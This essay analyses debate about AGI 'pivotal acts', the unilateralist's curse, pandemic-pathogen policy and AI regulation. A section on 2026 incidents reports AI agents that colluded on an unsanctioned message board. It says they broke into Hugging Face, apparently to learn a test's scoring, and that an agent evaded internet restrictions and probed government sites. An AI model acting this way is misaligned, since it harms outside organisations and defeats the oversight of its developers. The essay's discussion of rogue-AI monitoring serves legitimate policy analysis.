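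Idea A works less well between states. If an outside agency disabled an "irresponsible nation's" computers, that nation would regard it as an attack. A nation that expected such an attack would have the same reasons to hide and speed up its work that Critch attributed to labs. Idea A also includes little detail about who would carry it out. An EA Forum reader objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, since a worried lab gains nothing by assigning the task to the United Nations if it can't make the UN care. Yudkowsky wrote that Idea A sounded obviously impossible in real life. If evidence can't persuade governments to act, Idea A has nobody to carry it out.

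Another participant proposed a compromise in which a group develops safe AGI, tries to persuade governments to act, and keeps a unilateral shutdown as a back-up. One response was that this could easily amount to Idea B, depending on how soon the group thought it should use the back-up. Critch's argument also suggests that a sincere last resort would frighten rivals about as much as a first choice, because they can see or suspect that a lab is preparing to destroy their hardware but can't see how it ranks its plans.

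### Comparing the two routes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that the intention to carry out a pivotal act would cause problems. He wrote that a critic could argue either that a unilateral act is so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for a unilateral act wouldn't reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a multilateral one. Wentworth assumed that most critics meant the second. But he thought Critch had only listed the difficulties of acting alone, without arguing that they were even comparable to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together.

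Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act in isolation and ignoring the fear and panic that would spread while a lab prepared it. Wentworth replied that he had allowed for how others would react. In his view, aiming to act alone still made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which outweighed every other consideration.

Wentworth was right that the post contains no such comparison, but his own conclusion doesn't follow from a ratio of success probabilities. Let *u* be the probability that acting alone prevents a catastrophe, *m* the probability that joint action does, and *h* the amount that the intention to act alone adds to the risk of catastrophe. Acting alone is better only if *u* − *h* is greater than *m*. Suppose, as an invented example, that *u* is 2% and *m* is 0.1%, so acting alone is twenty times as likely to succeed. If *h* is 2 percentage points,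 *u* − *h* is zero, and joint action is the better choice even though it almost certainly fails. The two options are equally good when *h* is 1.9 points.

When both chances of success are tiny, even a very large ratio between them can amount to a small difference. Wentworth seems to have counted other people's reactions mainly as obstacles to carrying out the act. But *h* also covers cases where nobody ever carries it out. In the example, the plan fails 98 times out of 100, and by the time it does, rival developers may have spent years cutting corners because of it. A fuller comparison would also subtract something from *m*, because officials who learn how powerful AGI could be might start a race of their own.

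The value of *h* can't exceed the world's chance of surviving without the plan. Somebody who puts that chance at 0.5% must put *h* at half a percentage point or less, so in the example *u* − *h* is at least 1.5 percentage points and acting alone is clearly better. Somebody who puts the chance at 60% can readily believe that years of fear and racing would lower it by two points. This is probably part of why Critch's argument had so little effect on Yudkowsky, who thought the world had almost no chance of surviving. People who share Critch's doubts about pivotal acts may care just as much about extinction but think it is less likely.

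One participant illustrated the case for acting alone with a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. The participant argued that if it worked as advertised, people should obviously release it rather than wait decades for regulators to approve it. That may be right, but the example assumes that the virus works and starts at the moment of release. It therefore sets *u* at 100% and *h* at zero, and leaves out the years of preparation that worried Critch. Another LessWrong reader thought Critch's arguments were obviously true to some degree, but had not seen anyone weigh them against the opposing arguments in a way the reader found satisfactory.

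### A rule for a lab that finds itself able to act

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, wanted to keep the option of a pivotal act without years of planning for one. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he argued that a group that found it could destroy all competing AI projects would have learned that AGI was close, that AI was probably improving fast, and that regulation had been insufficient, since it hadn't stopped the group itself. He suggested a norm that a good person who stumbles into this position should take the opportunity. He doubted that the norm would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will ignore norms anyway, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first.

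This version avoids most of Critch's worries about recruitment and trust, because nobody has to join a hostile project. One reader questioned what the group would have learned, since an AI could disable rivals without showing that AI was improving especially fast. For example, it might spend a month finding bugs in Linux and in TensorFlow, a software library for building AI systems, and write something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

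A norm also has to be widely known to have any effect. Once labs know that well-meaning competitors will shut them down as soon as they can, they again have a reason to be first. Alexander answered that good people needn't race each other, but this requires them to recognise each other as good and to agree on what makes an AI safe. Critch had said that labs would race partly to apply their own theories of safety.

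Alexander was more concerned that a group might act before it was sure that its own AI was aligned. He thought normal cost-benefit calculation could deal with this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. There is a reason, even if every team is honest. In another invented example, five teams each have an unsafe AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. This is the unilateralist's curse, and a norm under which each team relies on its own calculation does not prevent it. Requiring a second team to agree would reduce the risk considerably, but the act would then not be fully unilateral.

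Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, took a stronger position when EA Forum members discussed *AGI Ruin*. He was more confident than Alexander that the first AGI systems would be capable of a pivotal act, although he left open whether anyone could align them. He therefore wanted AGI organisations to take the option seriously earlier and to centre more of their strategy on it. He argued that refusing would mean giving up in advance on futures in which early AGI is very capable, and treating an extreme-sounding strategy as worse than human extinction.

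Bensinger's accusation does not apply to Critch, who opposed the plan because he expected it to make extinction more likely. Bensinger is more persuasive on the need for analysis. If researchers treat the subject as taboo, nobody will know what to do if a lab becomes able to carry out a pivotal act. Critch's post itself analyses the subject, and the harms he listed come mainly from labs that intend to act. But Bensinger asked labs to centre their strategy on the possibility of a pivotal act, and a rival could hardly distinguish that from intending to carry one out.

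Bensinger cited as a precedent how nuclear weapons led governments to adopt mutually assured destruction, under which each side deters an attack by being able to destroy the other in return. The strategy was extreme and new, and he wanted the major players in AI to work out an equally clear-sighted one through open discussion. The comparison is awkward for his case because mutually assured destruction deters an attack only while neither side can disarm the other in one blow, and a pivotal act of this kind would disarm every rival AI project in one blow. Its nuclear counterpart is a first strike against the enemy's weapons, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

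## Whether governments act when shown dangerous capabilities

Critch's alternative to a private shutdown depends on outsiders helping with regulation. He wrote in April 2022 that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it gets to AGI, and can show them to neutral but influential people who had thought them impossible or harmless. If those people start to help with regulation, the company doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute. Critch thought there were many viable options of this kind, and one reader asked for three examples.

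Wentworth and Yudkowsky doubted that governments would respond in this way. Both cited gain-of-function research as a counterexample. In this research, scientists alter viruses and other pathogens in ways that can make them deadlier or better at spreading. They often do this to predict how a virus might evolve or to prepare vaccines.

### The analogy with dangerous pathogens

Wentworth wrote that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations. The best-known demonstration came in 2011, when two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Wentworth asked how an AI lab's demonstration was supposed to make the world's governments act together when these experiments had not. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned, which he said should be "vastly simpler", before they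 discussed the harder task.

By then, the US government had already reacted to the danger, though only partly. In October 2014, after the ferret experiments and several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review procedure.

Wentworth didn't think the analogy was great, but he thought its faults favoured his side. Everybody knows what a plague looks like, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and there is no giant economic incentive to make pathogens more dangerous. If governments fail at the easier task of handling pathogens, they will presumably fail at handling AI too. Another reader expected impressive AI demonstrations to add far more commercial pressure to build the technology than political pressure to restrain it.

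This inference holds only if gain-of-function research is easier to stop in every respect that matters, and in some respects it looks harder. A small team can do it in a single laboratory, while the leading AI developers need enormous data centres that inspectors can find. Low economic stakes can also leave a subject unregulated, because few politicians have a reason to think about it. One participant in the discussion vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts weren't focused on a ban, since they saw easier ways to make progress. If that is right, the lack of a ban in 2022 may partly reflect a lack of effort. The same participant had heard people suggest campaigning for such a ban as practice for AI. Their reasoning was that campaigners would learn what works, and that a clumsy first campaign about AI might antagonise the industry or make the issue partisan.

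Somebody else replied that pathogens threaten individual people much more than they threaten governments. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would be different, since states try to preserve themselves. This is probably the best answer to Wentworth, but the demonstration would also show the government a weapon, and it might close the private labs and carry on the work itself. Another reader argued that a demonstration strong enough to force governments to listen could start an arms race, and that self-driving cars, solving protein folding and passing an ordinary Turing test were clearly too weak. Critch's plan needs a stronger demonstration than these, of a capability that officials would still rather suppress than own.

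### The American ban on funding

US policy on gain-of-function research has changed a good deal since the exchange. A 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), told agencies to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also told them to suspend funding for such research in the US at least until a new policy was ready.

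The government took 441 days to produce the new policy, although the order allowed 120. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health called this the first explicit prohibition. Borderline projects can still receive money if an independent board finds they fall outside the definition. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

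The ban depends on federal funding. The government only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new statute. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, along with a legislative proposal if agencies lacked the necessary powers. Fourteen months later, the new policy left further measures for a working group to explore. The United States also "encourages global cessation", but this does not bind other countries.

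The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor biological research that uses AI rather than prohibit funding for it. The government thus treated AI more leniently than laboratory work, even in a policy meant to stop dangerous research.

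Microbiologists objected to the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes their professional society, ASM, as warning that the ban's broad categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had called the 2025 order promising but a threat to crucial research. AI companies can also argue that dangerous research is needed for defence, and they have far more money to make the case.

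Almost fourteen years and a pandemic that killed millions of people separated the ferret experiments from Trump's order. In the order, Trump cites COVID-19 as having revealed the risk and accuses the Biden administration of recklessness. This is awkward for Critch, who hoped that evidence would persuade neutral people before a disaster. The order is also somewhat awkward for Yudkowsky, because the largest funder of such research has now done part of what he dared Critch to achieve. But nobody has met his challenge yet, because private research in the United States can continue, as can research funded by other countries.

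### Wentworth's concession and the AI laws

Wentworth returned to his comment when LessWrong users reviewed Critch's post, probably at the end of 2023. He wrote that, given how the past year had gone, he should probably lose at least some "Bayes points" (credit as a forecaster), though not necessarily many, since there was still no ban on AI capabilities research and none seemed likely. But he accepted that the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping such work.

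He didn't list the events he had in mind. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. A few days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many officials who had ignored AI began to take it seriously once they could try it. That is roughly the process Critch described, although ChatGPT also set off a commercial race. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

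The strongest measures since then are European. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a real deterrent for a large company. However, the Act governs only models that companies put on the European market, so it would not cover a dangerous system that a developer trained in Texas and never offered in Europe.

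Two American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither requires developers to get permission before training a model. These laws would help officials learn about dangerous capabilities, which Critch's plan depends on, but they don't specify what anyone should do with the information.

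### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought they had done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

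This incident tests Critch's prediction better than a demonstration staged for policymakers would, because the agents harmed an outside company and sceptics couldn't dismiss it as a laboratory trick.

AI companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed in its highest cyber-risk category. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

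In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses delayed the company's work and show that a frightening event can change what a lab does. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and a competitor was free to continue.

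The US government did less. A senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, according to Axios (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026), so it wasn't a reaction to that disclosure. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

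The incidents also weakly test the idea that states react more strongly to threats against themselves. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. If the LessWrong participant was right about self-preservation, the probing might have led to binding rules, but the accord that followed was voluntary. Probing a website is much less serious than overthrowing a government, so the idea may still hold for a more serious threat.

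The breach was also unusually easy to understand. Officials know what a break-in is, and they can demand better isolation and monitoring. Wentworth was concerned about problems that are hard to notice, such as an AI that behaves well in every test and pursues something else once nobody can stop it. A government could respond vigorously to every visible incident and still miss a problem of this kind.

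### From regulation to a worldwide stop

Government regulation may not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system, and even a national ban may not stop such work in other countries. The argument for a pivotal act assumes that a single unrestrained project is enough to cause disaster, so by that argument the work would have to stop worldwide.

Suppose five governments each have an 80% chance of halting dangerous AI work on their territory after a serious warning. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly act, but the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8^5). Critch could point to the first probability and Yudkowsky to the second without disagreeing about any single government. In reality, the decisions affect each other. One country's ban may persuade others to follow, or it may increase the reward for a country that continues the work.

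The record since 2022 gives Critch some support. Officials who had ignored AI now write laws about it, Europe can penalise the largest developers, and labs have paused work after incidents, so it is hard to argue that evidence has no effect on institutions. Wentworth and Yudkowsky can reply that none of these measures amounts to a worldwide halt, and that the White House responded to the most alarming incident so far with a voluntary accord. The evidence still favours them on the question that separates them from Critch, which is whether governments will jointly stop dangerous AI. Critch may not have disagreed much. He told Yudkowsky that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that he didn't think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate.

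An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, since nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while Beijing calls it AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

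When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement limits how armies use AI but leaves companies free to build more powerful systems. On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

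A reporting channel can still be a first step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both countries, and it also only carried messages. They signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons nine years later. If AI diplomacy moves at that speed, it could succeed if dangerous AGI is decades away, but it would come far too late if, as Yudkowsky assumes, only months or a few years separate the first AGI from its imitators.

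## Acting alone or through many institutions

Asking other people for agreement gives them a chance to notice a mistake. A group that expects diplomacy to take years may decide that it can't wait for anyone's agreement, but if it acts alone, it gives up that check when it is most confident.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examined how often such mistakes would happen. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. The outcome depends on the highest of twenty estimates, which is much more likely to be too high than a typical one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the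 object is worth.

Nobody in the example has to be selfish or reckless. Bostrom and colleagues also describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI lab that carried out a pivotal act because it feared a careless rival would likewise be guessing about work it couldn't see.

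### Five actors and a harmful act

In the model, each actor estimates the true value of an act, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If a single actor has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the act's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only when it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten.

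Actors can correct for this without talking to one another by acting only when their estimates are well above zero, much as an experienced bidder offers less than the object seems to be worth. To bring the risk with five actors back to 16%, each must act only if its estimate is above about 0.83. The best threshold depends on what the actors believe before they look at the evidence. For acts that are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, so even a small group should be much more cautious than a single actor.

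The actors could also decide together. The table compares several ways of deciding under the same assumptions. It also includes a beneficial act with a true value of +1, because a rule that blocked everything would avoid every harmful act but also prevent this beneficial one.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single actor | 16% | 84% |
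| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any one of five, with an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | About 98.5% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | About 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well at both preventing the harmful act and allowing the beneficial one. Requiring everyone's consent almost eliminates the harmful act, but it also prevents the beneficial one more often than not, because a single pessimist can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the UN Security Council. The model therefore supports involving several institutions, but not giving each of them a veto. A worldwide halt to dangerous AI is an awkward case because, if it needs every country's cooperation, it resembles the unanimity rule in the last row.

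### How well a pivotal act fits the model

Probably very few groups could carry out a pivotal act. With two such groups, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 29%, and with three it is 40%. If the first group with an AGI is alone, the curse doesn't apply, and the chance of error is that group's own 16%. But counting only the groups that are able to act may be misleading. A lab that considers melting the world's GPUs monstrous won't build the machines to do it, so the groups that end up with the ability will mostly be ones that already liked the idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for any vote restricted to those who can act.

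The first group to build such machines also lacks useful evidence. If four rivals had the same machines and left them unused, the group could ask what they knew, but it can't learn anything from the inaction of rivals who have no such machines. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who can't consult one another go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would vote in favour, and they consider letting everyone affected vote as well. Yudkowsky didn't expect the owners of the big labs or their governments to knowingly go along with a pivotal act, so by his own account a vote that included them would probably go against it. He could answer that the voters would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues would let him keep that opinion as long as his actions deferred to the vote, but that is a lot to ask of somebody who believes that deferring means extinction.

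The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Researchers at the leading labs read the same papers, and they might all trust the same flawed test of alignment. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. However, a majority vote then approves the harmful act about 11% of the time instead of 3%, because a shared mistake can affect several votes at once. Correlated errors therefore reduce both the unilateralist's curse and the protection that majority voting offers against it, which is a good reason to consult people who don't share the labs' assumptions.

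Another difficulty is that the model assigns the act the same value whoever performs it. One team's AGI may be aligned and another's not, so there may be no single value for the teams to estimate. The curse also concerns only acts that do more harm than good. Someone almost certain that the world will otherwise end will see nearly any attempt as beneficial, and will be glad that several groups could try.

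Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against them, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, he probably wouldn't have leaked them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its criticism. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias in its favour may have done some good. Neither defence of mavericks applies well to pivotal acts, because the institutions that held mavericks back could hardly restrain a company with an overwhelming AGI, and a good average over many small gambles is weak support for a gamble that humanity may get to take only once.

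Yudkowsky's side can also use this model, because one optimist can decide for everyone to build an unsafe AGI. If building it has a value of −1 and ten labs can do it, the chance that at least one does is again 82%. If the four most careful labs agree to hold back, the chance is still 65%. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky wrote that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was gloomy about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. In the same passage, he credited Critch with reminding him that such gloom can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it.

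The unilateralist's curse therefore counts against a lab that shuts down its rivals on its own judgement, but it also supports some limit that binds the most optimistic AGI builder. Whether it supports Yudkowsky's position or Critch's more depends on how many groups could take each action. At first, one or two groups might be able to carry out a pivotal act, while the number able to build an AGI keeps growing, so a long delay increases the danger that an overly optimistic group will build one.

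### Critch's pivotal process

Critch agreed that humanity needed to change course, but he objected to getting the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. He set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted on the EA Forum on 17 June 2022. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop every other AGI but, unlike Yudkowsky, concluded that people shouldn't try to do the job with a single system.

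Critch's example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure. The system would also include a network of the non-nuclear pulse devices he had suggested in April, which would physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each contributed a part, for instance by designing the pulse devices or installing them in their own territory, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He admitted that the example needed many more details, and asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe.

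Critch preferred the process partly because he thought it safer, since it can happen piece by piece rather than changing the whole world at once. He also thought it easier, although he granted that working through many actors is usually harder. A unilateral plan to transform the world would constantly set off alarms, and a lab pursuing one would have to recruit people who think like "villains", a word he took from Wentworth. Critch added that the head of a technology company would find such recruits unnerving, because an employee willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the employer.

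The first reason is sound but limited. If one country installs emitters and they destroy a hospital's computers by mistake, other countries can find out before they copy the design. The second is less convincing as stated. Many actors may cause less alarm than one, but they still have to agree, and Critch said that humanity might not succeed. He claimed only that a pivotal process was safer and more practical to aim for.

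Bensinger questioned what "safer" meant here, pointing out that a project may be less likely to cause a disaster itself without making a disaster less likely overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, if a careful lab waits for a dozen institutions to approve each step, its own AGI may never hurt anyone, but a careless lab may finish first. The distinction is useful, and Critch can answer it only if the process also slows the careless lab.

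### Who would run the emitters

Yudkowsky asked how secure "way more secure" was, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused. He called whoever ran the emitters a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. He argued that a vague proposal sounds less frightening, but nobody can tell whether it is until somebody makes it specific.

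"Dictatorship" is an unfair description of what Critch wrote. Police forces in many countries enforce similar laws against forgery without a world government, and states could similarly run emitters on their own territory. The question about refusal is harder to dismiss, because if one country stays out, a rogue AI can run there, and the other states must either accept the gap in coverage or send a pulse across a border. The demand for specifics also applies to Yudkowsky, who had a preferred pivotal act but wouldn't name it.

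Other readers tried to work out what the system would involve. One, whose career was in hardware and software systems, argued that engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack remotely, without help from a superhuman AI. Such a computer runs code from read-only memory and accepts almost no input. But a machine that looks for rogue AIs has to read whatever traffic arrives, including traffic written by the AI it is looking for.

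The engineer sketched a partial solution. Many separate machines would inspect the traffic, and each could send only rigidly formatted alerts to an isolated supervisor. Each would also signal the supervisor about a hundred times a second so that it could detect a crash. A human would review every alert before anything fired. This would contain most break-ins, but even without a break-in, the system could fail because the detection method missed an AI or raised a false alarm.

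Another reader argued that a system with imprecise detection would either shut down computers everywhere or let rogue AIs through, depending on how readily it fired. If detection were precise, its designers would have to either solve a very hard problem with no later corrections or keep updating the software and defend the entire update process against attack. Neither reader was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour. The engineer also thought that a non-nuclear pulse would need an explosive warhead, which would make the emitters seem much like missiles, and asked what an American system would do about an AI in China or Russia.

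Spreading the emitters among many owners can also bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each of twenty operators can fire alone and has a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken pulse in a year is 18%. Requiring several operators to confirm an alarm would reduce that risk, but it would give a fast-moving AI more time to act. The institutions would therefore have to share the decision to fire as well as the work of building the network.

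These objections apply to an example that Critch had offered as a placeholder, and a better example might survive them. One commenter thought the debate had to turn to finding one. The commenter argued that it is at least clear how a world without the hardware for an AGI would be safe, and how an AGI might create such a world in a single act. The commenter knew of no equally concrete process, and thought the general advantages of involving many actors were irrelevant until somebody described one.

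### Defence instead of a first strike

The two halves of the immune system are very different politically. A country can make its own networks more secure without threatening anyone or needing permission, and it gains something even if its neighbours do nothing. The emitters, by contrast, involve force. A pivotal process that consisted mostly of defence would therefore avoid much of Yudkowsky's objection, provided that defence worked.

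*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that the case for a pre-emptive act depends on whether an attacker with molecular machines can overwhelm any defence. If so, the only protection is to stop others from getting the machines. If defensive machines are as easy to build and reliably win, building them makes at least as much sense as striking first.

Defence may not win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises the hope that aligned AI could strengthen defences enough to reduce the need for global agreements, but notes that attackers have often had the advantage historically, because they need only one of the many weak points a defender has to secure. The balance may also vary by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, while vaccinating millions of people takes months. A hostile AI could choose the field where defence is slowest.

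A later discussion, *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, considers what happens if researchers solve alignment and nobody carries out a pivotal act. More and more people might then control self-improving AGIs, and a single malicious owner could cause a catastrophe. One participant replied that people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future, and that the second might be much easier. Several institutions also seem more likely to share the second goal, since each would be protecting itself against the same threat.

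Another reader of Critch's post thought a lab's initial attitude hardly mattered, because a lab with an aligned AGI would ask it for advice, and the AGI would talk its owners into or out of a unilateral act, whichever was better. This assumes the AGI is aligned, which is what the lab would be least sure of. Someone else pointed out that a pivotal process might finish before anyone has an AGI to ask, for instance if governments prevent people from building one until researchers have solved alignment. The first reader accepted that this was possible but thought a Manhattan Project for the technical problem had much better odds.

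### Whether to stop talking about pivotal acts

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to the suggestion, which he saw in both of Critch's posts, that people should shun the concept of a pivotal act and those who speak well of it. He thought humanity was in danger partly because everybody adjusts their statements to fit the Overton window, always towards treating AGI as ordinary business. In his view, listeners notice the evasion and learn less from what anyone says. He preferred that people state their real views and accept the consequences, and hoped that their seriousness might spread.

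He also argued that somebody who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary should still want people to be able to discuss it, because otherwise humanity gives up in that 10% of cases. But public discussion may also do harm in the other 90%. If it lowers the chance of success there by one percentage point, it has to raise the chance in the 10% by nine points to break even. For somebody who thinks a pivotal act is 90% likely to be necessary, a gain of about a ninth of a point is enough to offset the same loss. Bensinger, who placed most of humanity's hope in a pivotal act, and Critch, who didn't, could therefore agree about the effects of speaking frankly and still disagree about whether to do it.

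One commenter argued that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, decision-makers will be less likely to trust or cooperate with them, which was the harm Critch's side feared. The commenter said the field needs that cooperation to influence AGI development, but didn't cite a case in which such advocacy had done this harm.

Bensinger also didn't want people to limit their search to processes. He worried that plans with many steps and participants would be like Rube Goldberg machines, so needlessly complicated that the part that actually saves the world is hard to find and check. His main opponent in the thread replied that the pivotal act framing itself narrows what people consider. By definition, it leaves out a programme with an 80% chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, or a set of small changes that together shift everyone's incentives.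 Bensinger answered that he had never objected to discussing processes, and that he saw complexity as one drawback to weigh, not a reason to always choose the simplest plan.

Each side seems right about the other's habits. People who look for a single decisive act will tend to overlook a programme that persuades nineteen developers out of twenty, while people who design such programmes will tend to overlook the one developer who isn't persuaded. Bensinger's opponent also doubted that pivotal acts carried much stigma on LessWrong, where in his experience readers were more likely to dismiss gentle steering as naive. He thought the wider world would be suspicious of many pivotal acts if it paid attention.

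A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act" because it draws an artificial line between kinds of action and encourages heroic schemes. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection that keep one failure from spreading. Nobody would base nuclear safety on armed police storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, even though that could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster.

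The comparison fits a laboratory that wants to be safe, but it is less useful for one that doesn't. A regulator can order a station to add another layer of protection, but Yudkowsky's argument is about a builder no regulator can reach. A defender of the term replied that people can't tell from general rules about complex systems when they have met an exception. Another participant was willing to drop the term but wanted to keep the underlying question of how humanity gets out of the period in which any new AGI could destroy it. The participant wrote that many plans sound somewhat helpful but don't achieve this, even in combination.

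Bensinger ended by offering to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously, while saying that, if humanity is saved, he sees a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be how. In return, he wanted Critch and the others to do the same for pivotal acts. Critch had already put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%.

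## Who has the right to impose a worldwide limit on AI

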